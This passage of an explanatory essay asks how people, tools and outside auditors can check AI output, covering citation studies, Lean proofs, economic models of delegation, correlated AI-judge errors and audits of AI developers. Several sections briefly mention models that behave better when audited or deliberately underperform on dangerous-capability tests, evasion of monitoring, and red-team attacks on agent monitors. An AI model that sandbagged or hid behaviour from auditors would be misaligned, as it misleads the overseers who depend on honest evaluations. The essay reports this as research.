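*Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' votes between pairs of AI answers. Users favored irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the answer, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found no significant preference for news sources with higher quality ratings. Developers use preferences like these to train chatbots, so a chatbot could learn to add citations that look good but don't support its answers.

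Researchers judging answers about science are more demanding. In *SciArena* (2025), they preferred answers whose citations were relevant and supported the claims attached to them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations. In a set of 169 comparisons, experts marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the list of references. These judges knew the subject and had access to the sources, so checking was easier for them than it would be for most users. They were also there to evaluate the answers, unlike most people who use a chatbot.

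### Few people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

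The researchers counted clicks on at most three sources per summary, and they collected the search pages in April, so some users may have seen different versions. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. But people don't seem to check much more when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students opened references most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12% of the time. They were satisfied with most of the answers, including those from chatbots with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to compare the chatbots, but the low rate of checking is consistent with the larger study.

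A better layout can get people to look at sources without getting them to read any. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people used a chatbot to research an essay on a disputed topic, such as gene editing. Participants moved their mouse over the source details about 25 times on average when these were always visible, in a sidebar or below the answer, but only about four or five times when they were hidden until requested. In every layout, most participants never clicked through to a source. Clicks were rarest, at 0.32 per person, when a preview appeared as the mouse passed over a citation. The preview may have seemed like enough of a check, though it shows only that a source exists and looks relevant.

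Ease of access still affects whether people use citations. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) reports that people who could preview citations beside the text used them more in their own writing as a conversation went on. Citations at the bottom of earlier messages took more effort to reach, which seems to have discouraged people from using them.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for 9.8% of the answers that had any, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. This could be because they already doubted those answers, or because some of the addresses were irrelevant. The researchers favour the first explanation, which follows Annette Baier's idea that people who trust someone monitor them less. The second probably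 had some effect too, since answers with random citations that participants had checked got an average rating of 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

An answer can be checkable without anyone checking it. This matters less when many people read the same claim, because one careful reader can warn the others. If 1,000 people read an article and each has a 1% chance of opening a source, somebody almost certainly will. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and if that user doesn't open the sources, probably nobody will. The 48% of developers who told Stack Overflow that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output may include some who rarely check it.

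### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. Mathematicians have long had to trust one another's work because nobody can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, reduces that need. A mathematician writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from what came before, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to rely on one copy of the software.

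A reader can accept a Lean proof without trusting its author or even understanding the argument. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to check one of his theorems this way because he still had small doubts about the proof. De Moura recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it. Two other mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, had ChatGPT write the Lean code for their solution to a problem with a $1,000 prize. They could rely on that code without trusting ChatGPT because Lean would have rejected a faulty proof.

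Someone must still read the theorem to check that it states what its author meant. Suppose an AI sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its code mistakenly defines every odd number as prime. The theorem becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the AI would not have proved the intended theorem. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

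In early August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each came with a Lean proof, so outsiders could check the results even though they couldn't use the model that produced them.

Critics turned to matters that Lean doesn't check. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve, which people would need to know to judge the model's reliability. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reported that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncredited, in the proofs. Mathematicians had already warned in June, in the Leiden Declaration, that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening proper attribution.

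A claim to have a formal proof is much less convincing if nobody can see the proof. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a result in theoretical physics and said an AI had formally proved it. Users of a Lean discussion forum, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), wondered what the proof was and which language it was in, since OpenAI hadn't said. One doubted that Lean's library covered enough of the physics. The paper did say that the solution had passed checks by hand, which a physicist could repeat. But for everyone else, the formal proof was another disclosure they had to take on OpenAI's word.

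### Decisions that nobody can check in advance

Fok and Weld stress that most of the tasks in this research, including medical decisions and predictions of reoffending, have no equivalent of a marked path. This is partly because the outcome depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can know. A judge can check whether an algorithm used the right criminal record, but not whether the defendant will come to court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever find out whether they would have come. Similarly, a lawyer who looks up the cases that a chatbot cites still can't check whether the argument will win.

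Explanations can still expose some mistakes in this kind of work. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such obvious errors are rare, because an AI often has a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the radiologist to reject a correct diagnosis. Even a radiologist who avoids that mistake has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

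## What does checking cost, and who has reason to pay for it?

People can have good reasons to use an AI without checking it, even if they know it makes mistakes. Checking takes their time, while much of the benefit goes to an employer, a customer or a patient. An organisation can therefore adopt AI widely and do worse work as a result, even if nobody trusts the AI too much.

### A worker who delegates to a less accurate AI

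*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, accept an AI's answer, or check the AI's answer and redo the task if they find a mistake. The worker picks whichever option suits them best, and the employer bears the consequences.

In their main example, the AI gets the task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses them 6 and 12, respectively. These numbers have no units, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 in effort. The employer bears 30% of any effort cost, for instance by paying more for a heavier workload, and the AI costs nothing to run.

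Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker (8 + 6) and 26 more to the employer. Using the AI lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The worker therefore loses 1.4 on average but saves 2.5 in effort, for a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 on average and saves only 0.75 in effort costs, for a net loss of 1.85.

Checking can reduce this loss. In the model, a worker who puts effort *s* into checking detects a mistake with probability:

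1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2*as*)

Here *a* is the worker's skill at checking, and the effort costs the worker *s*. The AI makes a mistake 35% of the time. Finding one is worth 8 to the worker, because redoing the task has a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success (0.75 × 14 = 10.5) and costs 2.5. The worker's gain from checking is therefore:

0.35 × 8 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2*as*)) − *s*

The first bit of checking finds the most mistakes, and even that is worth the effort only if *a* is above about 0.18. The table compares three workers who use the AI with what would happen if they worked by hand:

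| Skill at checking (*a*) | Effort spent on checking | Success rate | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | None | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 69% | 1.17 | −0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

The employer breaks even when the worker's skill is about 0.37. Workers with skill between 0.18 and 0.37 check the AI's answers, but they miss so many mistakes that the employer would prefer them to work by hand.

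All three workers know exactly how accurate the AI is. The first worker expects to do better than the AI but still uses it for every task. Telling this worker more about the AI would change nothing, because they have no false beliefs to correct. Judged by adoption alone, this would look like a success, even though the share of tasks done correctly fell from 75% to 65%. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overrate the AI delegate even more, so misplaced trust can add to the problem, but the problem can also occur without it.

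The researchers chose these numbers to make the effect visible. The effect also depends on the AI being clearly worse than the worker. In this example, the employer loses from unchecked AI only if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. AI already outperforms many professionals at some tasks, and in those tasks an employer may gain even if nobody checks.

Huang and colleagues also applied the model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. If the model is right, this clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's mistakes. The difference between 17 and 15 could easily be chance, though. The researchers meant the exercise to show how a hospital could use its own data, not to test the model.

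### Better AI, bonuses and training

Buying a more accurate AI can leave an employer in this position worse off. A faster worker, for example, can do the task by hand at a cost of only 1 but is poor at checking. With the AI that is right 65% of the time, delegating would save this worker 1 and cost them 1.4, so they work by hand. If the employer buys an AI that is right 70% of the time, delegating costs the worker only 0.7, so they start using it unchecked. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer is 1 worse off than before.

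Paying for good results may not help either. If the employer gives the first worker in the table a bonus of 1 for each success, the worker still accepts every answer unchecked, and the employer pays an average of 0.65 per task for no improvement. This worker starts to check only when the bonus exceeds 2.

The employer could instead pay the worker for checking, if it can observe the checking. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the same worker begins to check but finds only about 2% of the AI's mistakes. The reward works better for workers closer to the point where checking is worth the effort.

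Training looks more promising. Raising the first worker's skill from 0.15 to 0.4 would turn the employer's loss into a small gain. Huang and colleagues find that if improving either skill costs the same, it is usually cheaper to bring people up to standard by teaching them to check than by teaching them to work faster. However, people often learn to recognise mistakes by doing the work themselves, and they get less practice when an AI does it. This may be why the endoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI after they had begun using it routinely.

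### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. In their theory, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result becomes clear ÷ expert's experience

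The result of a decision may be clear within milliseconds, as when code doesn't run, or only after years, as when an investor backs a company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost of checking, even if the check itself takes an hour, because whoever approved the decision remains responsible for it. Experience lowers this cost because experts can often foresee the outcome. But experts charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their experience, hiring a better expert makes checking more expensive.

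A company automates a task when the AI costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result when doing so costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which AI can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to check 50, with 30 tasks in both groups:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
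| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 30 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 20 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two totals the measurability gap. Here it is 10 tasks (60 − 50), but 30 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where companies have reason to use AI without checking it. The gap can therefore understate the danger. They acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough measure of the pressure on human oversight.

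If AI became cheap for all 100 tasks and checking costs stayed the same, the safe zone and the risk zone would each grow to 50 tasks. The safe zone shrinks only if checking becomes more expensive or companies spend less on it. The researchers expect checking to become more expensive because AI will take over the routine work that turns beginners into experts, a problem they call the missing junior loop.

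The model implies that as computing power grows without limit, AI can do every task cheaply, but the share of tasks both automated and checked can't exceed the share people can afford to check. It also implies that if people do less routine work and don't replace it with other practice, they lose experience and checking costs rise.

These results follow closely from the assumptions. Computing power appears in the formula for the cost to automate but not in the formula for the cost to verify, so the model assumes that the cost to automate falls faster without explaining why it must. Catalini and colleagues do allow for tools that reveal mistakes sooner, and Lean shows how much such tools can help in mathematics. Only evidence from other fields can settle whether they will keep up with AI there. Their prediction of a "hollow economy", with high output but little real value, is even more speculative.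 They outline how this could happen but leave the full mathematics for a later version of the paper.

### Did AI spread first where people could check it?

Catalini and colleagues claim, without giving data, that the first widely used AI systems were for chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check their output in seconds. The claim is plausible for images, which people can judge by looking, and for code, which they can run. It is less plausible for chat, because a patient can't check a chatbot's medical advice in seconds and few people open the sources that AI answers cite. Chat may have spread because it is cheap and most of its mistakes do little harm.

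The Stack Overflow survey fits the claim better. Far more developers used AI to write familiar code than to run live systems, though ease of checking may not explain the difference.

Prices explain only part of how businesses use AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares otherwise similar tasks that businesses give to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Businesses used Claude 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Other factors seem to matter more, and the cost of checking could be one of them. However, the estimate is preliminary and does not measure checking costs.

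In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) looked for signs that work is shifting from producing things to judging them. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions by how much they involve producing a first version rather than judging whether it is correct. White-collar occupations with more production work had slower job growth, but this had been true since 2012, and the pattern did not change after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. So far, these data show little sign that AI has made judgement scarcer. A shortage of experienced people might take years to appear, because today's beginners would not yet have become senior staff.

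The strain on people who check could appear sooner if AI increases the amount they have to check. Gan describes this with a simple formula, which applies when people can't check everything:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* ÷ *L*

Here *m* is the share of output a computer can check, *V* is the amount of checking people have time for, and *L* is the amount they would need to do to check all the output. If a computer can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If AI then doubles the output, the share checked falls to 40%. If a computer can check everything, the share checked stays at 100% however much the AI produces.

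At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers less confident in their judgements. Each paper may be getting a less thorough check, although the conference may also have had to recruit less experienced reviewers as it grew.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to discourage people from submitting careless work. AI removes much of that effort without making papers equally easy to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because people who want to publish unreliable papers can keep using worse systems, and someone still has to check each paper.

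Ma's proposed remedy is a "blueprint", a structured map of a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions that readers can check piece by piece. Suppose a blueprint takes the author ten hours to make and saves one hour for each reader who checks the paper. It saves time overall if there are more than ten such readers, but the author still loses ten hours. Authors may therefore not make blueprints unless a journal or conference requires them.

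Even free checking would not remove all the human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide what they want. When a fifth of a 50-hour project consists of new decisions that an AI can't infer from the request, a person still has about ten hours of work, even if a computer can instantly check the result against the specification.

### When one AI checks another

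One objection to Catalini and colleagues is that AI can do the checking too, so the cost of checking will fall along with the cost of other work. They reply that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, in which case more output would appear safe without being safe. Their model includes a penalty for these shared errors, but they assume the penalty is large rather than estimating it.

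Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a second AI checks them and misses 10% of mistakes. If the two err independently, only 10 wrong answers get through. But if half of the mistakes are ones that neither AI can recognize, the second AI misses all 50 of those and 5 of the other 50, so 55 get through. The second AI is still useful because it catches 45 mistakes, but a company that expects only 10 to remain might stop paying people to look for them.

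Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

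*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. When all three models agree, a company has much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models tend to make different mistakes. But more independence did not guarantee better decisions, since the mixed group of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time.

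Other research also finds shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper kind of AI built for judging and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. But some of these errors may be in cases where the human raters disagreed. The results for the leading models could have the same problem, because accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake if a test's answer key is wrong.

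The strongest counterevidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), in which leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked longer pieces of work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in programming tasks. For comparison, if two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both make about 42% of the mistakes that either makes. Shared blind spots may therefore be a bigger problem for some kinds of work than for others.

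A different model may also help simply because it is a better checker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, and a weaker model from another developer was no better than the original model.

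*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding more AI judges can backfire. If a wrong answer is so convincing that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority of three judges will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. The paper also reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. A company that upgrades its AI should therefore remeasure how many mistakes its checks miss.

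### Checking costs and the decision to buy an AI service

A company that buys an AI service pays for both the service and any checking it does itself. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds that a high enough checking cost can make an AI model not worth buying. High checking costs may also lead buyers to prefer a model that is easier to check. At the same price, a model whose answer is worth $8 and costs $1 to check is a better purchase than one whose answer is worth $10 and costs $4 to check. A developer could therefore win customers by making its model's answers easier to check, even if those customers don't trust any AI.

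Checking costs also affect whether a company does the work itself. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models this choice for legal services. A company should do a type of work in-house if the number of cases each year is at least:

*F* ÷ (*pₒ* − *c*)

Here *F* is the yearly cost of keeping the necessary expertise, *pₒ* is the price of having an outside supplier handle a case, and *c* is the cost of handling it in-house. If expertise costs a company $60,000 a year, and handling each contract costs $250 through a supplier or $200 in-house, the company should do the work itself only if it has at least 1,200 contracts a year. AI can lower all three costs, so it could lead to more outsourcing or less.

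The formula has no separate term for checking, but buyers can add its cost to the supplier's price. If a company spends an extra $100 checking each contract from the supplier, the outside cost rises to $350 and the threshold falls to 400 contracts. A company with 800 contracts a year would then do the work itself, even though the supplier's price hadn't changed.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, add that a buyer may be unable to hand over responsibility along with the work. They expect companies to buy AI services as separate components when checking is cheap and a supplier can take responsibility for mistakes. One example is software that copies figures from documents, since a clerk can compare them with the originals. When checking is expensive or responsibility is hard to transfer, they expect one organisation to keep control of the evidence, the review and the final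 approval. An audit firm might buy software to extract figures but have its own staff approve the accounts. A law firm might let an outside AI prepare drafts but keep control of what it files in court. They illustrate this theory with examples but do not test whether companies behave this way.

Sellers can also check their AI's answers before customers see them. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models sellers who choose both which AI to use and how carefully to verify its answers. In the model, the threat of losing future business can make checking worth the cost.

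The threat of losing customers is weaker when they can't recognise mistakes. Suppose 20% of unchecked answers are wrong, and a seller can prevent all errors by spending $5 to check each answer. If customers notice half of the wrong answers and then leave, skipping a check carries a 10% risk of losing the customer, so the seller should check if each customer's future business is worth more than $50. If customers notice only one wrong answer in 20, the risk falls to 1%, and each customer's future business must be worth more than $500 to justify the check. Sellers of medical or legal advice may therefore have the least reason to check the answers that customers most need checked, unless an auditor, an insurer or a court makes mistakes more costly for them.

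## Can independent audits replace the checks that users cannot make?

An auditor's certificate can replace users' own checks only if the auditor refuses to certify bad systems. In the best-known experiment on this, auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audited usually passed those that broke the rules.

### When a certificate is informative

The value of a certificate depends on how hard it is for bad products to get one, as was true of the accuracy labels in the experiment with ten AI systems. A hospital that sees only the certificate can't tell how strict the auditor was, so it also needs to know how the auditor worked.

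The auditor needs a standard for the AI to meet, such as missing no more than 5% of tumours, because otherwise users can't tell what a pass means. The auditor also needs access to private material. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They argue that public information can't show whether a developer softened or withheld bad results, so auditors need material such as test logs, incident reports, interviews with staff and versions of the model without its safeguards.

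An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the developer. The auditor might examine the best-known product but not a riskier model that only employees use. Or the developer might protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company.

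Audits also go out of date. A developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

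Finally, someone has to publish the result. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier don't. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, is the only evaluator in the top tier and has nearly the same access as an employee. When a developer can block publication, a favourable review is weaker evidence, because readers don't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked.

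### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Fortune (2026) reported its launch in January. According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors accept much of what they are told, and at the highest they assume the developer may be trying to deceive them.

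| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, test logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in anything they don't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
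| 3: high | Years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

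After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled team might find such evidence in the fourth week. After a level 2 audit, the auditor could report that it repeated the developer's own tests and got the same results.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. If a million people use the system, a $1 million audit costs a dollar per user, much less than a user would spend trying to check the system alone. The researchers recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

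Systems may also behave better during an audit than afterwards. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. At level 2, auditors look for models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and try to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

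### Labels raise trust whether or not anyone earned them

Few users will read an audit report, but they may notice a label. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on how labels affect people's opinions of imaginary AI systems. The high-stakes system decided whether to invite the participant to a job interview, and the low-stakes system recommended music. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of its meaning. A more detailed label also listed seven principles from the European Commission's expert group. Participants then rated the system's competence and their intention to use systems like it on seven-point scales.

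| Experiment | AI system | Label | Rise in trust in its competence | Rise in intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (128 people) | Job applications | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Second (232 people) | Job applications | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| Second | Job applications | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| Third (846 people) | Job applications | Detailed | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Third | Music | Detailed | 0.77 | 0.55 |

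The label worked about equally well at low and high stakes, although the experiment could have missed a difference of half a point in people's intentions. This is a little surprising because de Almeida and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted labels more when the stakes were high.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simple label had twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same scenario and recruitment method. The third experiment is probably the best guide because it used a representative sample of the British public. But participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have made them suspicious, and products on sale seldom carry such a notice.

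These experiments are weak evidence about adoption, because no participant used an AI system and job applicants rarely get to choose whether an employer screens them with one. They are better evidence about trust, but the results are not entirely reassuring. The systems didn't exist, so participants couldn't judge whether a label was deserved, and a label on a bad system would presumably have raised trust just as much. Li and Aral found the same with links to sources, which raised trust even when they were broken or invented.

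Participants who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. If real customers react this way, developers will want a label once their competitors have one, and some will look for the auditor most likely to grant it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same incentive. The state requires the most polluting ones to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory used to choose and pay its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent teams to measure the emissions again. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

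The state learned almost nothing from these audits. Of every 100 factories, 59 were over the limit, but only 7 failed. Even if all 7 were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

The researchers then randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed the rules there for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Other teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

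Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment made the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but a calculation shows why they might work well in combination. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor next year's $500,000 contract. If a second team repeats one audit in five, the auditor still gains by lying unless exposure would cost more than $2.5 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.2). If the next contract is assigned at random, the auditor gains nothing by lying, so even a small penalty would deter it.

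### Who chooses the auditors of AI?

AI developers mostly choose their own auditors, as the factories did, and decide what the auditors may see. Brundage and colleagues would allow this at the lower levels, with rules on conflicts of interest. They would require funding from someone other than the developer only at level 3 and above. They also recommend a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, which could serve the same purpose as the second team in Gujarat.

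METR has removed part of the problem by refusing payment. It relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give METR access to their systems and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could withhold both next time, much as a factory could hire a different auditor.

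So far METR has published findings critical of AI developers. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence. In two other exercises, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. Despite these findings, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

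One evaluator's good record doesn't show what would happen if dozens of firms competed for developers' business. The Gujarat factory audits are a better guide to that, though an imperfect one. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions or rerun a test on a model, but it can't easily recheck whether managers take safety seriously. The factories also knew that the reports went to a regulator that could punish them, whereas an honest AI audit may change little if nobody acts on it.

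### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and let METR interview about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with significant uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

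METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any private information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

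Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to exactly the facts a sceptic would want to see.

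Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. With internal models included, scores since October 2025 have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but outsiders can't run their own tests on those models.

Readers must therefore trust that Anthropic's data were accurate, that METR interpreted them well and that the missing evidence supports the conclusion. METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Anthropic also withheld a few items altogether and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. The assessment's length and access resemble those of Brundage's level 2, at which auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

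The finding may not have hurt Anthropic, either. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress even if it alarms safety researchers. The critical review in May is therefore better evidence of METR's independence.

Outside assessments can disclose more than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's October agreement with METR, which is separate from the study of acceleration, also limits redactions to a few categories, such as customer data and some details of model design.

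### A discovery that the public cannot check

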